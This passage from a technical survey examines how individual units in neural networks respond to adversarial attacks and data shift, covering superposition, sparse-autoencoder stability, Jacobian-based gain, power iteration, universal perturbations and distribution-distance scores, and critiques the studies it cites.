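Their third experiment used ResNet18 image classifiers that had been through adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of features active, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and had no other hypothesis for it. One possibility is that adversarial training strips fine detail from the activations, which would make them easier to compress however the features are arranged. (There is also some doubt about which network they measured. The layer widths they give, 256 to 2,048, are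 those of the larger ResNet-50.)

Gorton and Lewis also counted active features. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while the weaker FGSM raised it only to 128. An increase is expected if features overlap, but an autoencoder may also need more features to describe any activation unlike those it learned from. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so their ResNet18 results show only that robustness training changes a proxy for it.

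Stevinson and colleagues designed a toy task in which every input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. They can therefore recompute the correct answer after an attack and discard attacks that change it. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack was 75.8% for four classes and 11.1% for eight.

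Their theory also predicts the direction of the attack, and PGD's perturbations matched it with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the main toy network is linear and the predicted direction is the gradient of the margin between two classes, which PGD would follow with or without superposition. The transfer results are more informative. Attacks made for one network fooled another trained from a different random start 5% of the time when the input features were independent, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement.

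They then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. They used the overlaps between the output weights to predict how strongly each attack would push the eight classes other than its source and target. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual pushes when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

But reducing the overlap did not make the classifier robust. Going from two dimensions to ten raised clean accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Among images classified correctly without an attack, the share still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the small change in accuracy under attack as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The same figures suggest that overlap in the last layer affects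 the form of an attack but doesn't determine whether it succeeds, perhaps because attacks can exploit earlier layers instead. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

There are also networks in which robustness and superposition increase together. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of "effective features" in a layer as

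F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder, so rarely used features count for little. In small image networks, adversarial training increased this number to as much as double on two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while deep layers ended with up to four times as many. Wider networks gained more.

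Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features as a defense, while networks without it drop features. This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose classifiers may have had little spare capacity because they had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. However, the two groups used different proxies, both of which depend on how well the autoencoders work.

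Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that overlap shrinks in some cases because adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features. In a toy dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. But the design made this outcome likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large and an attack scaled to the whole input could easily swamp the weak ones.

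### What overlap does to a list of sensitive neurons

If the overlap account is even partly right, vulnerability may be spread across many neurons. For example, if a feature is stored evenly across 400 neurons, each entry of its unit direction vector is 0.05. A push of length 1 along that direction raises the feature by 1 but each neuron by only 0.05. A neuron that moves by 0.2 for unrelated reasons then ranks above all 400 by size of change. Restoring any one of the 400 to its old value undoes only 1/400 of the change in the feature. The top of a ranking of single neurons can therefore miss the feature responsible, even when every score is correct.

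Some evidence favours short lists of units, including the concentration of fragile features in particular channels mentioned earlier. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. It also reports that the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of units as sparse-autoencoder features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. If so, neurons would be better units than they look.

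The grammar result concerns an ordinary task, where a model uses features much as it did in training. An attack can activate combinations of features that never occur in training, so it may involve more neurons. Even if it involved only 100, a top-ten list would leave out at least 90 of them.

### Are learned features more reliable?

Sparse-autoencoder features address the problem of spreading, since the 400 neurons become one unit. They also seem to capture most of an attack's effect. Stevinson and colleagues took attacked images that had all fooled a large vision transformer and replaced the model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, one layer at a time. At three of the four layers tested, at least 98% of the images still fooled the model. At the last layer, the reconstruction corrected 11% of them, but it also made the model misclassify 14% of the clean images. The features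 at that layer evidently miss some of the attack's effect.

A more awkward problem is that the features depend on the autoencoder's random seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, counting two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Many features reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability depends strongly on how many features the autoencoder keeps active at a time, with about 64% of features stable at 64 active, 56% at 128, and almost none at 256.

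The unstable features can be ignored for many purposes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them hurt the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But features that matter little on ordinary text may still matter under attack. Together, the unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, though each run divides it differently. A ranking could therefore treat that region as a single unit and score it by how far the activations move within it.

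Learned features can also be more sensitive than the network they describe. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that very small changes to a text could replace most of its most active features. Simple linear classifiers applied to the language model's own activations still recognised the text's general subject or tone, and their rate of missed detections rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. Even a harmless change, swapping one word for a synonym, left only 66% to 73% of the most active features the same, although the very strongest ones stayed on.

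The classifiers tested one broad property per dataset, so they may have missed some changes in the model's activations. Still, a large change in a learned feature may reflect the autoencoder's sensitivity rather than the model's, and the only way to tell is to test whether the change affects the model's output.

It makes sense to start with neurons or channels, since they need no extra training, and to restore the top 10, 100 and 1,000 as groups to see how much of the attack's effect restoring each group removes. If restoring ten neurons removes most of it, there is little reason to train an autoencoder. If it takes hundreds, learned features are worth trying, provided that they recur across several seeds and that the reconstruction error is scored separately.

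## Computing how strongly small input changes move each unit

Gain is the easiest of the four quantities to compute, because it needs only the network and some inputs, with no attacks or interventions.

### Backward and forward passes

Deep learning software computes derivatives by applying the chain rule to each operation in the network, either backward or forward. A backward pass starts from the activation of a unit i and works back to the input. It returns the gradient ∇hᵢ(x), which is one row of the Jacobian J. A forward-mode pass starts from an input direction v and carries it through the layers alongside the activations. It returns Jv, the rate at which each unit's activation changes as the input moves along v.

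For a layer of 512 units and an input of 3,072 numbers, computing the whole Jacobian takes 512 backward passes or 3,072 forward-mode passes. Each backward pass can cover a batch of images. If a program sums unit i's activation over 64 images and differentiates the total, it gets a separate gradient for each image, because each activation depends only on its own image. Batch normalisation has to be in evaluation mode, because in training mode it makes each activation depend on the other images in the batch. A channel has an activation at each position, so the backward pass usually starts from their mean, which gives a single number to differentiate.

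### The worst case for each budget

Write g for the gradient of one unit. To first order, a change δ moves the unit by g · δ = Σ gⱼδⱼ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δⱼ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The term gⱼδⱼ is largest at δⱼ = ε · sign(gⱼ), where it equals ε|gⱼ|. Adding up the terms gives

max g · δ = ε Σ |gⱼ|.

An ℓ2 budget limits the combined change to all the input numbers, so an attacker should change those with larger gradients more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and δ = εg/‖g‖₂ reaches this limit, so the worst case is ε‖g‖₂. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker should change only the input number with the largest |gⱼ|, and the worst case is ε times that |gⱼ|. In general, the worst case under an ℓp budget is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the ℓp′ norm with 1/p + 1/p′ = 1.

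The choice of norm can greatly affect how far an input change can move a unit. For example, suppose two units both have gradients of length 1, but one responds to a single input number and the other responds equally to all 3,072. Input changes within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can move either unit by up to 0.5. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they can move the first by up to 0.03 and the second by up to 1.74.

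A pixel that is already white cannot get brighter, so ε should be replaced by the room left in the direction of the gradient's sign wherever that room is smaller than ε. This matters most for pictures with large black or white areas, such as MNIST digits. ReLU units that are off have zero gradient, so for them it helps to differentiate the sum inside the ReLU instead. For h3 in the three-unit example, that sum is −0.2 and the absolute entries of its gradient add up to 2.2, so an ε above 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09, can switch the unit on. This threshold is exact in a network's first layer and an estimate in later ones.

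A unit's gradient can differ from one input to the next, so to rank units we average over the reference distribution. We should average the norms of the gradients, because the gradients themselves can cancel. If a unit's gradient is (1, 0) on half of the images and (−1, 0) on the rest, its average norm is 1, but its average gradient is zero. The average norm measures sensitivity to changes tailored to each image, while the average gradient only describes the effect of applying the same change to all of them.

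Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* about an interpretability tool from Anthropic that averages a language model's Jacobian over many texts and token positions. They warn that the averaged Jacobian may not behave like any of the individual Jacobians. They show that the size of the averaged response to a direction equals the average size of the response multiplied by two coherence factors between 0 and 1, one for consistency across token positions and one for consistency across texts. A direction with strong but inconsistent effects can therefore have almost no effect in the average.

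### Structured perturbations and noise

When only certain kinds of change are possible, we can write δ = Bz, where each column of the matrix B is one permitted direction and z holds the amounts. The units' activations then change by JBz, so JB replaces J. Computing each column of JB takes one forward-mode pass, so with five permitted directions, five passes cover all 512 units. If the norm of z is at most ε, the largest change in a unit with gradient g is ε times the dual norm of Bᵀg.

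If B has a single column of ones, which brightens every pixel equally, a unit's response is the sum of its gradient entries. An edge detector, whose positive and negative gradient entries cancel, has a response of zero, although its worst-case movement may be the largest in the layer. For blur or fog, which are not simple additions, the column is the derivative of the altered image with respect to severity, evaluated at zero severity.

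Adding independent random noise with standard deviation s to each input number makes the unit's activation vary with standard deviation s‖g‖₂, so ranking units by their sensitivity to this noise gives the same order as ranking them under an ℓ2 budget.

### The direction that moves a whole layer most

Each unit has its own worst direction, but an attacker can add only one perturbation to an image. Power iteration finds the direction v of length 1 that makes ‖Jv‖₂, the movement of the whole layer, as large as possible:

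1. Start from a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Jv with a forward-mode pass.
3. Compute w = Jᵀu with a backward pass from Σ uᵢhᵢ, treating u as fixed.
4. Divide w by its length, use the result as the new v, and repeat until ‖Jv‖₂ stops growing.

The final ‖Jv‖₂ is the largest singular value of J, written σ₁, and v is the corresponding singular vector. The method works because each round multiplies v's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so v turns toward the direction with the largest singular value. It converges slowly when the two largest singular values are nearly equal.

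Unit i moves by uᵢ, and its share of the layer's movement is uᵢ²/‖u‖². For example, if two units have gradients (3, 0) and (2, 2), the iteration starting from v = (0, 1) gives (0.71, 0.71), then (0.90, 0.43), then (0.93, 0.37), and settles at (0.93, 0.36). In that direction the units move by 2.80 and 2.58, so their shares are 54% and 46%. These movements are slightly below the units' maximums of 3 and 2.83 because each unit moves most in a different direction.

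A unit can have a high gain but a share of almost zero if its gradient is nearly perpendicular to v. Computing several singular vectors helps catch such units. Across all the singular vectors, a unit's squared movements add up to the squared length of its gradient. The shares also depend on each unit's arbitrary scale, so it's best to divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation first.

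Power iteration is most useful where the full Jacobian is too large to store. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) used it in *Chaos in reason* for the attention layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Attention lets every token influence later ones, so the relevant Jacobian covers the whole sequence. They ran 50 rounds per layer and found that the largest singular value was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the sequence length. The feed-forward layers treat each token separately, so they could compute those Jacobians exactly.

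### One perturbation for many images

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, extended power iteration to other norms and to many images at once. They looked for a single perturbation v that solves

maximise Σₓ ‖J(x)v‖_q^q subject to ‖v‖_p = 1,

where the sum runs over a batch of images. The solution is a (p,q)-singular vector of the images' Jacobians, stacked on top of each other. The number p sets the norm of the budget, and q sets how much the units' movements count. With q = 1 all movements simply add up, while with a large q the few units that move furthest dominate.

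They used p = ∞, for which each round replaces v by

sign(Jᵀψ(Jv)), with ψ(u) = sign(u)|u|^(q−1) applied to each entry.

This method reduces to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) when it is applied to a single image and the layer is replaced by the loss. The stacked Jacobian of 64 images for an early layer of the image classifier VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes to store, but the iteration only needs products of the Jacobian with vectors, which can be computed without storing the matrix.

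They computed perturbations for three networks from 64 images, changing no colour value by more than 10 out of 255, and tested them on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The fooling rate, the share of pictures whose predicted label changed, was 60% for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet50. With a better choice of q, the rate for VGG-19 levelled off at about 63%. Using only 16 images gave a rate of 56%, whereas the earlier method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed roughly 3,000 images to reach 60%.

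Khrulkov and Oseledets wanted to fool networks and did not rank units, but the product Jv shows how much each unit moves on each image. Their results also give reason for caution about such rankings, because a larger singular value did not always go with a higher fooling rate. In VGG-19, the perturbation for one layer had a singular value of 785 and fooled the network on 60% of pictures, while the perturbation for the next layer had a singular value of 1,275 and fooled it on 33%. They suggest that the comparison works better between whole networks, and ResNet50 did have both the smallest singular values and the lowest fooling rate. But VGG-16 had larger singular values than VGG-19 at all four layers they list for the two networks, and it was harder to fool. The arbitrary scale of the units in each layer may explain some of these mismatches.

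Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) describe a later version in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*. Each round keeps only the largest entries of the perturbation, so that it alters at most 5% of the pixels. Perturbations computed from 256 images had fooling rates from 15% for EfficientNetB3 to 95% for ResNet152, with 52.5% for a vision transformer. They fooled all nine networks more often than the dense perturbations did, but the comparison isn't fair because the sparse attack could change its chosen pixels across their full range, while the dense attack could change each pixel by at most 10 out of 255.

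The best q was 1 for all nine networks, the lowest value tried, whereas Khrulkov and Oseledets found that about 5 was best for VGG-19. With q = 1, moving ten units by 0.1 each adds as much to the attack's objective as moving one unit by 1. The fact that q = 1 worked best hints that many moderate movements may do more damage than a few large ones. If so, the top-ranked units would be a poor guide to the attack.

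### Growth per layer

Researchers who treat a network as a dynamical system, with layers in place of time steps, measure sensitivity by the finite-time Lyapunov exponent,

λ(x) = (1/L) ln σ₁(x),

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the input to layer L. It is the average growth rate per layer of the fastest-growing small perturbation. If σ₁ is 5 after 16 layers, λ is 0.10, so the perturbation grows by about 11% per layer. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, also define it between any two depths, which makes it possible to find the part of a network where the growth happens.

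In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) mapped the exponent over the inputs of small networks trained to tell points inside a circle from points outside it. High values formed a ridge along the boundary between the two classes. The ridge was sharper in deeper networks and fainter in wider ones. A wide network can separate the classes even if only its output weights are trained and its hidden weights are random, so the task requires less stretching of the space near the boundary.

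The same pattern appeared on MNIST, in a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The exponent was small or negative for typical examples of each digit and larger for inputs between digits, where the network also made more errors. As an attack gradually turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary and then fell again.

Ordinary, confidently classified images lie mostly in the flat regions, while an attack has to cross a ridge. Ranking units by their average gain over clean images may therefore miss those that become sensitive only near the boundary. It would be sensible to compute a second average over images the network is unsure about. The ridges faded with width, and modern networks are hundreds of times wider than the MNIST network, so it is unclear how much difference this makes in them.

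### How gains vary between images

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, studied the variation in a unit's gain directly. They began with class selectivity, which is the difference between a unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and its mean activation for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two. It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They trained networks to have higher or lower class selectivity by adding a term to the loss.

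Lower selectivity raised a ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, but it also made the network more vulnerable to FGSM and PGD attacks. The influence seems to go both ways, because adversarial training raised selectivity, and training on randomly altered and mixed images lowered it.

To explain the trade-off, they computed the ℓ2 length of each unit's gradient on each image, then divided its standard deviation across images by its mean. This ratio was higher in the more selective networks. They propose that a selective unit is easy to move only on certain images, so an attack on any one image has fewer units to exploit. In less selective networks, units are easier to move on nearly every image. Those networks were still more robust to corruption, so a high average gradient length does not imply weakness against every kind of change.

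The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. The selective networks also had a smaller Jacobian from input to output, which could by itself explain their resistance to attack. The norms also don't match, because Leavitt and Morcos measured gradients for an ℓ2 budget but attacked with an ℓ∞ budget.

Their ratio is still worth reporting next to the mean. A unit with a gain of 1 on every image has the same mean as a unit with a gain of 10 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest, but the ratio distinguishes them. The ratio also stays the same when the unit is rescaled, unlike the mean.

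### Language models

Tokens are discrete, but language models convert each one into a vector, called its embedding, that can change by any amount. All of the methods above therefore work on text when the embeddings are treated as the input. They can also roughly estimate the effect of real edits. One backward pass computes the gradient g of a unit's activation with respect to the embedding at each position. Replacing any single token, which changes its embedding from e to e′, then changes the activation by roughly g · (e′ − e), where g is the gradient at that token's position. This linear estimate is often wrong because a replacement is a large change.

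Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, avoid derivatives and simply add random noise to the embeddings. They use the word "susceptibility" for a layer's response to this noise. (Elsewhere in this field, the word means a response to a change in the data distribution.) If r(x) is the layer's activation vector on prompt x, and rₖ(x) is the same vector with the k-th sample of Gaussian noise of scale s added, their measure is the average over k of

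(‖rₖ(x) − r(x)‖ / (s‖r(x)‖))².

For small s, this is approximately the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, divided by ‖r(x)‖², so it is an average-case measure for a whole layer. One could also use the same runs to rank units, because the mean square of one unit's displacement, divided by s², estimates the squared length of its gradient.

The raw score depended heavily on prompt length, and longer prompts often gave lower scores. One likely reason is that independent noise on many tokens partly cancels when the model combines them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the length, and used the distance from that line in place of the raw score. Comparing units across prompts of different lengths requires a similar correction.

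In Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the score peaked near the last layer, while in the 8-billion model it peaked earlier. To test whether the peak matters, the researchers added a vector meant to improve reasoning to the activations of one layer at a time. On 500 mathematics problems, this raised the 8-billion model's accuracy from 82.4% to 85.4% at the peak layer and to 84.2% at an early layer. The difference between the two layers is six problems, which is weak evidence that the most responsive layer is special. The researchers were also trying to repair reasoning failures, not to find weaknesses to attack.

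The noise must be small enough for the response to be linear and large enough for its effect to exceed rounding error. In the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, the displacement of later layers grew almost exactly in proportion to the noise (as the noise to the power 0.993). When the noise was below a certain size, the displacement stopped shrinking and stayed at about 0.0005, a limit set by 16-bit arithmetic.

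Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated exact Jacobians for every layer of three language models, using 1,000 text samples for each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the product of the layers' Jacobians had an effective rank of 6.7 out of a possible 4,096. In OLMo 3 7B, training reduced the effective rank from about 326 to 42. If so few directions carry most of a perturbation, a handful of singular vectors would be enough to describe how the final layer responds. However, effective rank gives most weight to the largest singular values, so an attack might still use one of the weaker directions. Fernando and Guitchounts also passed each token through the layers on its own, so their results leave out any disturbance from other tokens.

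Fernando and Guitchounts also score single coordinates, but they use the columns of each layer's Jacobian. A column describes how one coordinate affects the next layer, while the gain in this section comes from the rows, which describe how a unit responds to what comes before it. The two scores can give quite different rankings.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports extremely low rank in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but for a "detached" Jacobian, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as constants. This Jacobian is less suitable for measuring sensitivity because it leaves out how those parts respond when the input changes.

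The studies differ on where in a language model perturbations grow. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they shrink in the shallow layers and grow in the deeper ones. Jaca and colleagues found rapid growth in the first few layers, then a plateau, then shrinkage at the end. Their evidence is stronger because they used many random directions and saw the same pattern in a second model, whereas the earlier study illustrates its claim by changing single coordinates on the sentence "Cats are animals".

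Studies agree more on how layers combine. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that training makes each layer of the Pythia language models stretch perturbations more, while the directions that consecutive layers stretch become less aligned. Fernando and Guitchounts also found little more alignment between neighbouring layers than chance would produce. The perturbation that one layer stretches most is therefore rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, which helps to explain why multiplying the worst cases of separate layers, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet, gives such a loose bound.

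### What each method costs

The table gives the number of passes for one input and a layer of 512 units. A backward or forward-mode pass usually takes two or three times as long as an ordinary forward pass.

| Method | Result | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Full Jacobian | Exact gain of every unit, for any budget | 512 backward |
| One chosen direction | Response of every unit to that direction | 1 forward-mode |
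| Structured family with k directions | Response of every unit to the whole family | k forward-mode |
| Power iteration, 50 rounds | Worst direction for the layer, each unit's share, and the Lyapunov exponent | 50 forward-mode and 50 backward |
| (p,q)-singular vector, 60 rounds | One perturbation for all images, and each unit's movement | 60 forward-mode and 60 backward for each image in the batch |
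| Noise, 50 samples | Gradient length of every unit, with an error of about 10% | 51 ordinary |

For 512 units and 1,000 images in batches of 64, the exact calculation takes about 8,000 backward passes, which is practical. For a language model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, it takes less compute to make a shortlist using noise and compute exact gradients only for the units on it. The shortlist should be generous because noise measures the ℓ2 length of a gradient, which gives too low a rank under an ℓ∞ budget to units that respond weakly to very many inputs. This method also misses ReLU units that the noise is too small to switch on.

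## Measuring how far units move under attacks and shifted data

Gain predicts how far a very small change could move a unit. To measure how far a real change moves it, we have to run the network on changed inputs and compare the activations. How we compare them depends on whether each changed input has an original.

### Inputs that come in pairs

An attack produces pairs, each consisting of an image x and its altered copy x′. Zhang and colleagues score a channel by its average absolute displacement over N pairs:

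sensitivityᵢ = (1/N) Σ (1/d) ‖hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′)‖₁,

where hᵢ(x) is the channel's whole grid of activations, d is the number of positions in the grid, and the sum runs over the pairs. In each layer they keep the k channels with the highest scores, which in several of their experiments means the top 10%. Once the attacks exist, two forward passes per pair are enough to score every channel in the network.

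The formula takes absolute values at each position before averaging, so a channel's score reflects movement of its response from one part of the picture to another, even if its mean activation doesn't change. For example, if a channel has two positions and its activations change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), its mean activation stays at 0.5 but its score is 1. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar shift when they mapped the regions that channels responded to. Under attack, the most sensitive channels began responding to noisy backgrounds, while the least sensitive ones kept responding to the same regions. They show only three channels of each kind per network, which illustrates the pattern but doesn't measure how common it is.

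Taking absolute values also discards the direction of movement, so it helps to store the signed average too. If its magnitude is nearly as large as the absolute average, the attack pushes the unit the same way on most images. As with any raw displacement, it is best to divide the score by the channel's standard deviation over clean images before ranking.

A few channels often move much more than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found a clear gap between the top 10% and the other channels. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that a small subset of channels in the middle of an encoder responded disproportionately to perturbations that artists add to pictures to stop image generators from imitating them. If movement is measured on raw activations, though, a few channels with a large scale would produce the same pattern.

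### Do the units that move most cause the error?

Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2019 with two networks that are small by current standards, a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. They used PGD to push images into a chosen wrong class, then ranked the units of the last hidden layer by displacement and, separately, by contribution to the wrong class, which is the unit's activation on the attacked image multiplied by its weight towards that class.

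The ranking of units by movement agreed moderately with the ranking by contribution. Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the rank correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, with a mean of 0.428 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship). On ImageNet, it was above 0.40 for more than half of the classes. A correlation of 0.428 means that one ranking accounts for about 18% of the variance in the other.

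Zhang and colleagues conclude that sensitive units contribute most to the error, but their numbers don't support a conclusion this strong. Their contribution measure doesn't account for how much a unit's activation changes. A unit whose activation stays at 5 under attack can contribute a great deal, while one that falls from 5 to 0 contributes nothing, even if its fall removed the evidence for the correct class. Units that are nearly always off also score low on both sensitivity and contribution, which raises the correlation. Multiplying the weight by the displacement would have been better. Each class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so this product is exactly the mediated effect on the wrong class's score.

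They also compared the top 20 units of the two lists by counting the edits needed to turn one list into the other, and report a mean similarity of 0.554. But by the formula they give, two equally long lists with nothing in common already score 0.5. (Some of their classes score below 0.5, so they may have calculated it differently.)

Their comparison of layers is more useful. They ran attacks aimed at ten different target classes and listed the most sensitive channels for each. The lists were similar across targets in the lower layers but differed widely in the upper layers. They suggest that lower layers detect edges and textures, which all classes share, while upper layers detect features of particular classes.

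Layer width may explain part of this pattern. VGG-16 has 64 channels in its first layers and 512 in its last, so two random lists of 20 channels would share about six channels in the first layers but fewer than one in the last. However, Zhang and colleagues also found high overlap among all ten lists in the lower layers, and ten random lists would almost never have a channel common to all of them. One list is therefore reasonable for the lower layers, but a list for the upper layers should either specify the target class or average over many classes.

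### Why the sensitivity ratio jumps after a ReLU

The ratio of displacement to clean activation, which Zhang and colleagues use to compare layers, is

ratioᵢ = (1/N) Σ ‖hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′)‖₁ / ‖hᵢ(x)‖₁.

Under PGD, the average ratio grew layer by layer through VGG-16. But under Gaussian noise, it peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then rose gradually. Zhang and colleagues attribute the early peak to low-level feature detectors, which react to the fine detail in noise.

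They also measured the ratio on both sides of the last four ReLUs. These are the values under the strongest attack, which could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255:

| Convolutional layer | Ordinary network, before ReLU | Ordinary network, after ReLU | Adversarially trained, before ReLU | Adversarially trained, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 9.96 | 0.42 | 2.52 |
| 11 | 1.42 | 9.12 | 0.62 | 3.22 |
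| 12 | 1.54 | 20.59 | 0.89 | 4.05 |
| 13 | 1.88 | 15.83 | 0.66 | 8.24 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ReLUs amplify the error and convolutions reduce it. But a ReLU cannot amplify a displacement. For any two numbers a and b,

|ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| ≤ |a − b|,

so an activation never moves further after the ReLU than before it. The ratio rises because the ReLU shrinks the denominator even more than the numerator.

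For example, a channel with four positions might have sums of (−2, −1, −1.5, 0.1) on the clean image and (−1, 1, −0.5, 1.1) on the attacked image. The total displacement is 5 and the total size of the clean values is 4.6, so the ratio is 1.09. After the ReLU, the clean activations are (0, 0, 0, 0.1) and the attacked ones are (0, 1, 0, 1.1). The displacement falls to 2, but the denominator falls to 0.1, so the ratio rises to 20. Near-zero denominators are common in late layers. On CIFAR-10's small images, each channel in the last three convolutional layers of a standard VGG-16 has only four positions, and often few or none of them are active.

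The values before the ReLU are more reliable. They still grow with depth in the ordinary network, from 1.18 to 1.88, and they are much lower in the adversarially trained network.

Summing the movement and the activation over all the images before dividing avoids this problem. Suppose the channel above has a total activation of 10 on a second image and moves by 2 there too. The average of the two ratios is (20 + 0.2)/2 = 10.1, almost all of it from the first image. Dividing the total movement by the total activation gives 4/10.1, or about 0.4, which describes the channel much better.

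### Comparing two collections of inputs

When the changed inputs have no originals, as with scans from a new machine, we can only compare a unit's activations over one collection, A, with its activations over another, B. The simplest score is the standardised shift in the mean:

shiftᵢ = (mean of hᵢ over B − mean of hᵢ over A) / (standard deviation of hᵢ over A).

A unit's activations can change a lot without changing their mean. For example, if a unit's activation is 1 on every input in A, but 0 on half the inputs in B and 2 on the other half, its mean is 1 on both. The Wasserstein distance detects such changes. It is the smallest average distance that the activations in one collection must move to match those in the other. For two collections of equal size, we can compute it by sorting the unit's activations in each, pairing them in order, and averaging the absolute differences. In this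 example, the distance is 1.

The Wasserstein distance is never larger than the average absolute displacement, because the true pairs are one way of matching up the values. It can be much smaller. If a change swaps a unit's activations on two images, from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0, the average displacement is 1 but the Wasserstein distance is 0. So it is better to use the average displacement when each changed input can be paired with its original.

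*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) uses a cheaper version that needs only the means μ and standard deviations σ:

((μ_A − μ_B)² + (σ_A − σ_B)²) / σ_A².

For a single unit, the numerator is the exact squared distance if the activations are normally distributed. The activations of ReLU units pile up at zero, so it is safer to compute their distance from the sorted values.

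In *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019) tested whether such distances are related to errors. They trained networks to recognise tumours in microscope images from one scanner and tested them on images from two others. They computed the Wasserstein distance for each filter in the last convolutional layer, using the filter's mean activation on each image, and averaged over the filters. A simple network's accuracy fell from 88.0% on the original scanner to 51.2% and 78.4% on the other two. When they randomly altered the colours of the training images, accuracy on the other scanners rose to 80.2% and 82.3%, and the distances fell sharply.

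Larger distances generally went with lower accuracy, although the relationship wasn't one to one. Stacke and colleagues didn't standardise the activations, so some of the differences between separately trained networks may reflect the scale of their filters. To find sensitive units, we would keep the separate distances instead of averaging them.

No score of this kind can detect a change in how units vary together, a limitation that *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) notes for its own average of one-dimensional distances. If two units that used to be active on the same inputs are now active on different ones, each can still have exactly the same distribution as before. To catch such changes, one can also score directions that combine several units.

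### Channels that react to a change of style

With more than two collections, we can compute a unit's mean over each one and take the standard deviation of those means. Guo, Qi and Shi (2023) did this in *DomainDrop* for PACS, a set of 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). In the last block of a ResNet-18, they found many channels with quite different means between styles, which they call domain-sensitive channels.

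To find style-sensitive channels during training, DomainDrop attaches a small linear classifier to a layer and trains it to identify an image's style. A channel's score is its average activation on the image multiplied by the classifier's weight from that channel to the correct style. The classifiers were fairly accurate at every depth, so style information isn't confined to the early layers. At each training step, DomainDrop picks one layer at random and switches off a third of its channels, choosing those with higher scores more often. After training, the network uses all its channels.

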